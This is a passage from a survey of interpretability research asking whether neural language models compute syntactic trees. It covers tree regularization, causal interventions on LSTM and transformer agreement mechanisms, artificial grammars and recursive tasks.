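Tree regularization also changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. The 16-layer model became slightly worse on text like its training data but better on the Penn Treebank, where its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 49.1 to 44.6. In another experiment, a model learned to predict words from Wikipedia while its trees came only from newspaper text, and regularization raised its perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 331.5 to 411.1. This increase disappeared when the model also learned to predict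 some of the newspaper text.

Nandi and colleagues also trained Sheared Llama to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentences with negation, where the usual direction of inference reverses. For example, "The man does not own a mammal" implies "The man does not own a dog", but not the other way round. Accuracy on these sentences fell from 50.3% before this training to 1.9% after it, but only to 43.5% with tree regularization. They take this as a sign that the model learned fewer shortcuts. But accuracy still fell, so tree regularization prevented most of the drop without teaching the model to handle negation.

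### What this adds about cause

These experiments are better causal evidence than the earlier correlation because they include a random-tree control. The two 16-layer models trained with the extra loss differed only in the trees used, and the model with correct trees did better on both grammar tests. So training a transformer to separate the right constituents improves its grammar, at least on these tests.

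Tree regularization doesn't show that the encoders of 2022 generalized because they had become tree-like, since it uses correct trees, while the tree score can be high for any tree that fits. The regularization also affected only a small part of each model. The 16-layer model did best when two of the eight attention heads at layer 12 were constrained, rather than all eight. Nandi and colleagues argue that most tasks need a mixture of hierarchical and other computation.

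They also recovered trees from the constrained heads' counterparts at every layer of the 16-layer model. These trees were close to random at layer 1, matched the correct trees increasingly well up to layer 12, and were close to random again by layer 16. The model seems to build syntactic representations and then use them to predict the next word, which isn't a syntactic task. This raises a further problem for Murty and colleagues' tree score, which uses only an encoder's final layer. A low score is weak evidence against hierarchical computation, because the network could have done that computation in earlier layers.

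*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) gives language models trees more directly, by adding a component that lets each word draw on vectors for the phrases in a parser's tree. BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.58% to 83.12% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 79.95% to 84.61% for Llama 3 8B. This shows that large models can still benefit from explicit syntax. But the parser also supplies trees for the test sentences, so the improvement is weaker evidence about what the models compute by themselves.

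The most direct test would be to train a network to raise its own tree score without giving it any trees. In *BabyLM Challenge*, a Stanford student project that Murty co-advised, Little and Ravoson tried this by adding a loss term when training a small GPT-2 model on 10 million words of text. A large weight on this term raised the tree score considerably, but accuracy on BLiMP never exceeded 54%, compared with 69% for the same kind of model trained without the term. A smaller weight did less harm but still didn't beat standard training.

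This is weak evidence against a causal link, because the method was so slow that Little and Ravoson shortened every sentence to ten words when computing the extra loss and stopped runs once performance began to fall. Still, the failure is consistent with how the score is calculated, since a network can raise its tree score by making the wrong spans depend more on their context, without making the right spans more independent.

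## Interventions on the network's internal states

Interventions change a trained network's internal states while it processes a sentence, whereas tree regularization changes the network through training. Amnesic probing and DISCOVER's edits to symbolic roles are both interventions, but the most common are simpler ones that remove units or swap states between inputs.

### Removing units and swapping states

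A unit is one of the numbers in a hidden state. To remove a unit, a researcher sets it to zero or to an average value whenever the network computes it. The researcher then repeats a behavioural test. If accuracy falls, the network depended on that unit in some way.

A swap replaces a hidden state from one input with the corresponding state from another. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the hidden state for "keys" at one layer. They then run it on "The key to the cabinet", replace the state for "key" at the same layer with the saved one, and let the later layers run as usual. Before the swap, the model might give "is" a probability of 0.07 and "are" 0.02 (invented numbers). If it gives "is" 0.02 and "are" 0.06 afterwards, whether the verb is singular or plural depends on something in that state.

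The effect of a swap depends on the layer, because a transformer moves information between words from one layer to the next. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found that swaps worked best on early words in early layers, on the words in between in middle layers, and on the last word before the prediction in late layers. Swapping "key" in a late layer might therefore change nothing, because later words already carry its grammatical number.

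Replacing a whole state also brings over everything else that distinguishes the two words. To swap number alone, one looks for a direction a (a vector of length 1) that carries number, and replaces only the part of the state along it:

h′ = b + (s · a − b · a)a

Suppose the original state, for "key", is b = (1, −2), the saved state, for "keys", is s = (3, −1), and grammatical number lies along a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b · a = −1 and s · a = 1, so the new state is (1, −2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4). It has the same value along a as the state for "keys" and still matches the state for "key" at right angles to a.

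### Testing for a stated procedure

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a framework that uses swaps to test whether a network follows a particular procedure. The researcher writes down the procedure with its intermediate values, pairs each value with a part of the network's state, and makes the same swap in the procedure and the network. If the two then give the same answer for nearly all pairs of inputs, the network behaves as though it were carrying out the procedure.

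The two ways of doing sums with brackets show why intervening on internal states is a stronger test than an ordinary one. We can stop the calculations of 8 − (3 − 1) and 9 − (5 − 1) just before the closing bracket and move one intermediate value from the second sum into the first.

| Value swapped | In 8 − (3 − 1) | In 9 − (5 − 1) | Answer to the first sum after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bracket | 2 | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
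| Running total | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The two procedures agree on every sum but disagree after a swap. Causal abstraction therefore offers a way round the same-function problem.

The test depends on swapping the right part of the network's state. If the researcher swapped everything the network had in memory, the answer would be 5 under either procedure, because the network would finish the second sum. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger's group, finds the right part by training the direction a until swaps along it change the output as the procedure predicts. Boguraev and colleagues used this method to find their directions.

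### Two number units in an LSTM

In the best-known removal study, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on nonsense sentences. They removed each of the LSTM's 1,300 units in turn and tested agreement on constructed sentences. Only removing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where removal lowered it by less than 10%.

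| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet … | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet … | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets … | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Neither matters when the verb comes right after its subject, because at least ten other units also encode number. Those units switch to the number of each new noun, so they lose the subject's number when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb.

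The number units avoid this by using the LSTM's gates. At each word, a unit's memory C becomes

C_new = f × C_old + i × (new value)

where the gates f and i are between 0 and 1. Suppose the unit stores a singular subject as −1. At "boy", i is close to 1, so the unit stores −1. At "cars", an ideal unit would have f = 1 and i = 0, which leaves 1 × (−1) + 0 = −1. The number of "boy" then reaches the verb intact. The real units came close to this pattern.

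The number units' gates need a signal that determines when to hold a value and when to update it. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict how deep each word was in the syntax tree, then examined the units that contributed most to its predictions. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, then switched off abruptly. It also had unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units, in the directions needed to make those units hold their values.

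The evidence for what unit 1150 does is weaker than the evidence for the number units. It comes from the unit's activity and connections, and from removing a group of syntax units together, which reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors. Still, a unit that distinguishes the main verb from the verb of an embedded clause does something a nearest-noun rule can't. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial rules can't fully explain this network's success on agreement.

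### A failure predicted from the mechanism

If only a few units can carry number past an attractor, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it must store the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmer" until "watches". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted that the network would get the inner verb, "watches", wrong.

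They tested this in Italian, partly because Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network handled nested sentences better than the English one. To check that the mechanism wasn't an accident of one network, they first trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting points. In all 20 networks, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance when the subject was plural and the attractor singular.

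The test sentences varied in whether the second subject and verb came inside the first pair or after it, and in whether the second subject was next to its verb. The examples below are translations.

| Sentence | Predicted accuracy on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|
| The son says that the boy loves … | good |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy knows … | good |
| The son that the boy observes avoids … | no prediction |
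| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids … | poor |

The results matched. The network made almost no errors on the first two types. On the third, it made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance. On the fourth, when the two subjects differed in number, it fell below chance on the inner verb but stayed above chance on the outer one. The outer verb is further from its subject than the inner verb is from its own, so distance can't explain the difference.

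Here, internal analysis revealed a weakness that earlier agreement tests had missed, with the network scoring close to people on them. The failure shows in the network's behaviour, so a broad enough test might have found it by luck. But the analysis of the units guided the search and correctly predicted which of the two verbs the network would get wrong.

Lakretz and colleagues also asked 61 Italian students to spot agreement errors in the sentences. The students also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. The difference is unlikely to come from a shortage of training text, since the network was trained on about 80 million words, more than a child hears in three years.

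### Do transformers fail in the same way?

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on similar English sentences. The models made few errors on the inner verb when it came right after its subject. When three words separated the two, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", all four models performed below chance on "holds".

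That sentence has a singular inner subject among plural nouns. When the inner subject was plural and the other nouns were singular, the English LSTM fell below chance but the transformers didn't. A memory that can hold only one grammatical number should cause errors in both cases. All the models also made more errors with singular subjects, so the transformers' failure may be due more to a preference for plural verbs than to the LSTM's mechanism.

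Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison with people was unfair, because people get instructions and the models had none. The Italian students, for example, had 40 practice sentences in each session and feedback after every answer. When Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, the language model Chinchilla did at least as well as people with 7 billion weights, and better than people on almost all the nested structures with 70 billion. Both versions improved with eight examples. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews the dispute.

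In later tests with deeper nesting, Hardt (2025, *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*) found that GPT-4 stayed highly accurate with three or four levels of nested clauses, while people have great difficulty beyond one level. Three other models did much worse than GPT-4.

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models comprehension questions about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". The accuracy of three models without extended reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from about 80% at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six. From the third level on, they did better when the events were plausible, probably because they relied on meaning when they failed to parse the structure. Versions that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate. All these models are now out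 of date, and the questions test more than agreement.

The below-chance result therefore doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers. Deep nesting still lowers accuracy, but at depths where people mostly fail too. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 used a syntactic tree to analyse "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology". But that tree is part of the model's written output, so it doesn't show how the model processes sentences it isn't asked to analyse.

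Interventions suggest why transformers might avoid the LSTM's problem. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes an experiment on a two-layer transformer trained on agreement. In three of four training runs, blocking a single attention link between the subject and the verb position cut accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth, some of the information took another route, and accuracy collapsed only when the links in both layers were blocked.

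Larger models can have compact mechanisms too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, an open language model, to ten units at the subject, one attention head that passes on the subject's grammatical number, and three units that raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

An LSTM must carry the subject's grammatical number forward through every word, whereas a transformer can look it up when it has to predict a verb. The transformer can do a separate look-up for each verb, so an outer subject needn't interfere with an inner one. These studies leave open how the attention head finds the right noun, and whether it uses a syntax tree to do so.

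### Subnetworks for subtasks

Removal can also show whether a network divides a task into parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. Three of the pictures followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". A network might detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it might learn a single template for the whole rule.

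To find out, they searched each trained network for the smallest set of weights that could handle "inside" alone. They ran two checks, using sets of pictures in which the odd one out broke only one half of the rule. If the network had separate parts, the selected weights should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the network without those weights should do better on "touching".

Most of the networks showed this pattern to some degree. But with a rule about touching and the number of shapes, one image network had a small, separate part for touching, while its handling of number was more spread out. In three cases the pattern didn't differ significantly from that of a network with random weights. The comparison with random weights matters because a search through millions of weights can find a subnetwork that does a task even if training didn't create it.

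They also trained a small BERT on sentences from Marvin and Linzen's templates. The rule was that the subject and verb must both be singular, and the subtasks were to detect the number of each. Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation more consistent in BERT, but pretraining the image networks did not have this effect.

These results show that ordinary training can produce separate parts for separate subtasks, which is one ingredient of composition. But the rules only join two yes-or-no conditions, so they don't test whether a network can use the result of one combination as input to another. Lepori and colleagues also leave open whether networks with separable parts generalize better to new combinations.

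### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

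The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91% for Gemma and 12.72% for Mistral, but only 0.76% for DeepSeek, less than the average for random units. The method clearly found important units in some models, but it may not have found any in others.

The three kinds of agreement in BLiMP (subject with verb, noun with determiner, and pronoun with the noun it refers to) shared 15–23% of their units with one another, and only 6–8% with other areas of grammar. No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets. So these models don't seem to have general syntax units, but they may have units for agreement in general.

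One control weakens the evidence for shared units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with one that changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact, and identified the units that responded most to the change. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, close to the 15% at the low end of the range for agreement, so some of the shared units may simply respond to odd words. The researchers also measured activity at the end of the sentence, where it may reflect an earlier error rather than how the model computes the correct verb form.

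### Swaps across constructions and languages

Swapping internal states can test more directly whether constructions share a mechanism. If a direction learned from one construction also controls the model's behaviour on another, the model probably processes both in the same way. In 2025 Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used this approach on English filler-gap constructions, such as questions and relative clauses, where a word like "what" stands for an object missing later in the sentence. They found that language models process these constructions in similar ways.

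Boguraev and colleagues extended the method to 15 languages in 2026, using four models of up to 3.4 billion weights. They learned a direction in one language and used it for swaps in another. In one English pair, the sentences begin "I know that she saw" and "I know what she saw". The first needs an object, so "the" is a likely next word, while the second can end there. A successful swap makes the model predict the next word as if it had read the other beginning. They also used swaps to test subject-verb agreement and the gender of pronouns.

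For all three constructions, directions learned in one language changed predictions in other languages significantly more than predictions for unrelated constructions or random word pairs. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found the same trend with a different method, comparing subject-verb agreement units in Gemma across 57 languages.

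The directions also worked when the researchers tested them on different output words. This is evidence that they represent grammar and don't only match words with their translations, which was possible in principle because the sentences were close translations of one another. The results are good evidence for shared grammatical features. But each direction represents only one distinction, such as singular or plural, so the results provide little evidence about how a model builds a sentence's structure.

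A study of German articles suggests the opposite. The German word for "the" depends on both gender and case, and the same form is used for several combinations of the two.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, changed the weights of six language models instead of their hidden states. They trained each change to turn "der" into "die" in one part of the table of German articles, such as from masculine to feminine in the nominative, and to leave the rest of the table unchanged. The changes often affected other genders and cases anyway. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts.

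Spillover isn't enough to show this, because a general rule for gender would also affect more than one case. Comparing two ways of changing "der" to "die" is more telling. One changes masculine to feminine, and the other changes a feminine dative to a nominative. A model that represents gender and case separately should need different changes for these. In the models that read text in both directions, the learned feature often responded similarly to both, as if only the words mattered. Some similarity is expected however a model represents gender and case, since raising the probability of "die" and lowering that of "der" pushes the weights in similar directions either way.

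### Damage from removal

Removing units can do unrelated damage, just as removing directions can in amnesic probing, because setting a unit to zero may give the later layers a state unlike any that occurred in training. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' checks show how much the details matter. The table gives the average drop in accuracy.

| Share of units removed | Set to | Selected units | Random units |
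|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing the selected units always does more harm than removing random ones, but most of the harm seems to be general damage when the units' activations are replaced with average values or when larger sets are removed. A removal result from a single setting is therefore hard to interpret, even with a random control.

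This objection applies less to the LSTM's number units. Removing one of them affected only plural subjects or only singular ones and had no effect on short sentences, a pattern that general damage wouldn't produce. Swaps also reduce the problem because every value comes from a real run of the network, although a partial swap can still produce a combination of values that no real sentence would.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a part is unused because removing it has no effect. Another part may have taken over, as the second route did in the small transformer's fourth training run.

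A clear result may still support only a narrow conclusion. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) swaps the outputs of attention heads between sentences with different subjects, including in languages whose verbs don't change with the subject. A swap can alter the verb's probability even in those languages. The paper concludes that the heads it identifies help predict the right form in context but don't always encode agreement.

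### Mappings that are too flexible

The objection to causal abstraction is more fundamental. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any procedure if the mapping between the procedure's values and the network's states can be any function. In their experiments, a flexible enough mapping let language models with random weights pass the swap test perfectly on a task the models couldn't do.

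The reason is much the same as with powerful probes. If different inputs leave different hidden states, a flexible mapping can identify the input from the state, compute the procedure's value, and write back a state that leads to the right output. The mapping, not the network, then carries out the procedure. Andreas similarly proved that an unrestricted φ brings tree reconstruction error to zero.

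The usual response to Sutter and colleagues' proof is to restrict the mapping. Boguraev and colleagues limited it to a single direction, trained it for 100 short steps and tested it on new sentence pairs. They also tested it on meaningless outputs, such as "dog" for a singular subject and "run" for a plural one, to which it should not transfer. A single direction can add very little computation of its own, so the proof is unlikely to undermine their positive results.

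The restriction assumes that networks store such values along straight lines. If a network stores the value of a bracket nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it. Nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the mapping should be. The best safeguard is to test competing procedures and an untrained network with the same kind of mapping, and check whether the favoured procedure still fits the trained network best.

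### From a number to a tree

Most of these studies found mechanisms much simpler than building a syntactic tree. Subject number takes one of two values, so a network can get it right in most sentences by storing one value and releasing it at the right point. The LSTM did this. It had units for agreement and a unit that tracked the main clause, but it couldn't handle a second long dependency nested inside the first, which a general tree-building procedure could do.

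Many of the sentences in these experiments also fit the rule that the verb agrees with the first noun, so a mechanism could get agreement right on them without being sensitive to the syntax tree. For example, swapping internal states on "The boys near the car greet the guy" can show that the model uses the number of "boys", but not whether it chose "boys" as the subject or as the first noun.

To show hierarchical computation, a researcher would need to find the value of a whole constituent, replace it with the value of another, and show that the rest of the sentence's meaning changes accordingly. They would then need to do the same for a larger constituent that contains the first. The bracket test makes such a swap at one level. Researchers have looked for similar intermediate values in language models by studying questions that take two steps to answer.

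## Networks trained on artificial languages with known rules

Researchers who write an artificial language themselves know the correct tree of every sentence, because their own program built it, and they can calculate the best possible prediction of each next word. The words also have no meanings that could reveal the structure. When researchers look for tree structure in a network trained on English, they have to rely on linguists' trees, and nobody knows the ideal procedure for predicting the next word.

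Most of these languages come from context-free grammars, whose rules replace one symbol with others regardless of what surrounds it. For example, the rules S → A B, A → a b and B → b a turn the start symbol S into A B and then into a b b a, which has the tree [[a b] [b a]]. When a symbol has several rules, a probabilistic grammar gives each one a probability.

### Deeply nested grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on grammars with seven levels. In the hardest grammar, every level below the start symbol has only three symbols, and each can be expanded in three or four ways into two or three symbols on the next level. The strings are typically about 250 symbols long and contain only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Many short stretches could belong to several constituents, and identifying the right one requires the rest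 of the string.

Given the first 50 digits of a new string, the networks produced completions that mostly followed the grammar to the end. Memorisation can't explain this, because the grammar allows roughly 10⁸⁰ strings, far more than the networks could have seen in their training data of about 5 billion symbols.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict, for each digit, which symbol stands above it at each level of the tree. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent on the hardest grammar. Level 6 is just above the digits, and level 2 is just below the start symbol.

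| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, learned to fill in masked digits instead of predicting the next one. Its hidden states contain less information about the top of the tree, probably because 20 or so neighbouring digits are usually enough to fill a gap. The amount of the tree a network encodes therefore seems to depend on how much its training task requires.

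The probe could read the lower levels of the tree earlier in training. After 2,500 training steps, the probe on standard GPT-2 reached 99.5% at level 6 but did no better than on an untrained network at levels 2 and 3. The trained networks stored information about a constituent at its last digit or right beside it.

The textbook method of parsing is dynamic programming, which solves small spans first and stores the results for reuse. To establish that digits 1 to 6 form an A, it checks that digits 1 to 4 form a B, that digits 5 and 6 form a C, and that A → B C is a rule. If a network parses this way and stores each result at the end of its constituent, it needs attention from position 6 to position 4 to retrieve the result for B. Allen-Zhu and Li found attention of this kind. After they subtracted the average weight for each distance, the remaining attention was strongest from the end of one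 constituent to the end of the nearest earlier one.

They call this strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, but they didn't intervene on the attention to test whether the networks relied on it. Their fixed-attention network suggests that a network can do without such attention. Each of its heads averages over a set number of preceding digits, whatever they are, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of constituents. Yet the tree is just as readable from its hidden states. Its predictions were also closer to the true probabilities than standard GPT-2's, with a divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046 (0 would be a perfect match). The divergence was 0.0009 for a network whose attention depended only on relative positions, and 0.0004 to 0.0006 for networks whose attention could also depend on the content.

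### The inside-outside algorithm

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, gives the best possible predictions of a masked word when the text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Training a network to predict words could therefore lead it to parse, even without parse trees in its training data.

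Take a small invented grammar with these rules:

| Symbol | Rules and probabilities |
|---|---|
| S | P c (0.5), a Q (0.5) |
| P | a b (0.4), b b (0.6) |
| Q | b d (0.2), d d (0.8) |

Suppose the last symbol of "a b ?" is missing. The inside pass works upwards from the symbols and calculates how likely each higher symbol is to produce each span. P produces "a b" with probability 0.4, and Q produces "b ?" with probability 0.2 if the missing symbol is d.

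The outside pass works down from S and calculates how well each possibility fits the rest of the string. A final c comes from the rule S → P c, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A final d comes from applying S → a Q and then Q → b d, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The missing symbol is therefore c with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3.

In "b b ?", the inside pass still finds a possible Q at the end, because it uses only "b ?". The outside pass rules out Q, which can only follow an a, so the missing symbol must be c. A rule based only on the preceding symbol would also have allowed d.

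For longer strings, the inside pass uses the formula

inside(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, k) × inside(C, k+1, j)

where the sum covers every rule for A and every point k at which the span from i to j could divide. Like the compositional equation, this makes the value of a span depend only on the values of its parts. The outside pass then brings in the context.

Zhao and colleagues trained BERT-like models on text from an English-like grammar and looked for these quantities in them. A small neural probe predicted the algorithm's probability that a span is a constituent, with a correlation of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. With a linear probe, the correlation for ten-word spans was 0.51, so the evidence for long constituents depends a good deal on the probe.

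### The order in which parsing emerges

Such studies examine trained networks. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) points out that these studies don't address how training finds a parsing procedure or how much data that takes. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed this process using a randomly generated grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every symbol can expand into two or three others, which allows 1,872 tree shapes.

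Transformers with 6 or 12 layers learned to predict only the last symbol of each string. The test strings had 27 symbols and a tree with three branches at every node, a shape found in about one in 8,000 training strings. The error fell in steps, with a plateau after each.

| Stage | What the network could use |
|---|---|
| 1a | The two symbols before the gap |
| 1b | The same two symbols, and the fact that the last constituent has three symbols |
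| 2 | The lowest two levels of rules |
| 3 | All three levels of rules |

Parley calculated the heights of the plateaus from the grammar alone. In stage 1a, a network cannot distinguish whether the last constituent has two symbols or three, so its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 3.4 equally likely symbols. In stage 1b, it is equivalent to a choice between two. The measured errors agreed well with the calculations.

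Linear probes could first read the tree symbol above the neighbouring group of three at stage 1b. This makes sense because a complete group of three just before the last group is good evidence that the last group has three symbols too. The symbol above the group before that became readable at stage 2, and the symbol above the first nine digits of the string at stage 3.

The probes also showed that information about the highest constituent had emerged by about the middle layer in both the 6-layer and the 12-layer transformer, while predictions of the missing symbol kept improving through the second half. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. This division didn't appear when every training string had the same tree shape, which made parsing unnecessary. In that case, a three-layer network reached the best prediction for one more stage at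 each layer.

The plateaus are the strongest part of this evidence because their heights don't depend on any probe. The evidence for an outside pass is weaker. Predictions would improve in later layers if the network ran one, but also if it combined the stored constituents in some other way. Parley neither probed for the outside probabilities nor intervened. There may well be other solutions, since *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites work in which the upward pass was enough, the downward pass was reduced to a single final layer, and trained transformers could find that solution.

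If networks work as Parley describes, their representations of constituents are independent of context in the middle layers but not in the final layer. This is another reason not to conclude much from a low tree score there.

### Balanced brackets

The ideal procedure for strings of balanced brackets, such as [ ], is simpler. It adds each opening bracket to a stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the next closing bracket must match the one on top. An attention head could do this by always attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that did.

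*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that such heads are not typical. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns looked nothing like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random starting point. Across 40 starting points, the average difference between two networks' patterns on the same string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

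They also proved why this can happen. For a simplified two-layer transformer to predict perfectly at every length, the main requirement is that each matched pair of brackets cancels out, so that inserting "( )" somewhere earlier has no effect on the prediction. Suppose every opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and its partner contributes the negative of that vector. For "[", the total is

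[₁ + (₂ − (₂ = [₁

which leaves only the square bracket to be closed. Attention that gives every bracket the same weight is enough to compute this total, up to scale. Wen and colleagues confirmed that networks with uniform attention could learn the task with over 99% accuracy.

In this example, the total records which brackets are open and at what depth, just as the stack does, so the network tracks nesting perfectly even though its attention shows no sign of it. The result is a reason not to infer a network's procedure from attention alone, but it isn't evidence that these networks ignore hierarchy. Inferring a procedure from a single weight matrix is also unreliable, because Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can share a given weight matrix and still compute different functions.

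How completely matched pairs cancelled, a property of the whole network, was more informative. On strings about 16 times longer than those in training, accuracy was well below perfect, and it was lower in networks whose matched pairs cancelled less completely. Adding a term to the training loss to encourage cancellation improved accuracy on long strings.

Wen and colleagues leave open the possibility that attention is sometimes interpretable. When they fixed the format of the first layer's output in one particular way, the average difference between networks dropped to 0.24. Their objection applies only partly to Allen-Zhu and Li, who combined attention with information read from the hidden states.

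### Procedures reconstructed from recursive tasks

A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to smaller parts of the same problem. Adding one to a binary number is a simple case. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1 and the procedure stops. If the last digit is 1, it becomes 0 and the procedure repeats on the digits before it. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers on this task. One attention head, which they named a recursion head, behaved differently once the output reached the digits that the recursion changes. To find out what the network was doing, they altered the digits it had already written and the signals that mark each digit's position.

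Altering the digits made little difference, but altering the positions changed where the network switched from copying to writing new digits. The network computed in advance where the final run of 1s began and how long the answer should be. It then copied everything before the last 0, wrote a 1, and filled the remaining places with 0s.

| Input | Copied | Added | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
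| 1011 | 1 | 100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 10011 | 10 | 100 | 10100 | 10100 |
| 111 | – | 100 | 100 | 1000 |

This shortcut does not work for a number made only of 1s, because there is no 0 to change. The network got every such number wrong, usually by writing one 0 too few, and this error accounted for 91% of its failures. The reconstructed procedure predicted both which inputs would fail and what the wrong answer would be, which is a more direct check than most studies of internal computation offer.

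The learned procedure also depended on digit order and learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), which have nothing to do with the task. When the digits came in reverse order, the network wrote 0s until it had written a 1 and then copied the rest. Changing one of those 0s to a 1 made it start copying early, and it copied the rest correctly about 93% of the time. With a much lower learning rate, the recursion head didn't form.

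Adding one to a number takes a single chain of recursive steps, but listing the labels of a branching tree takes two recursive steps at every branching point, one for each side. If a tree has *a* at the top, *c* on the left and *t* on the right, a preorder listing gives *a c t* and an inorder listing gives *c a t*. The networks could produce preorder listings for trees of unfamiliar shapes but failed completely on inorder listings.

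The input already listed the labels in preorder, so a network could solve the preorder version by copying the labels and skipping the brackets. Its attention patterns suggested that it did. The high preorder score is therefore no evidence of recursion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inorder version has no comparable shortcut. Networks could learn to carry out one step of an inorder listing at a time, but they used different tricks for different depths.

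### What transformers can represent

When a network fails at a task, its architecture may be incapable of the task, or training may not have found the right weights. Theorists can show that an architecture is capable of a task by specifying weights that work.

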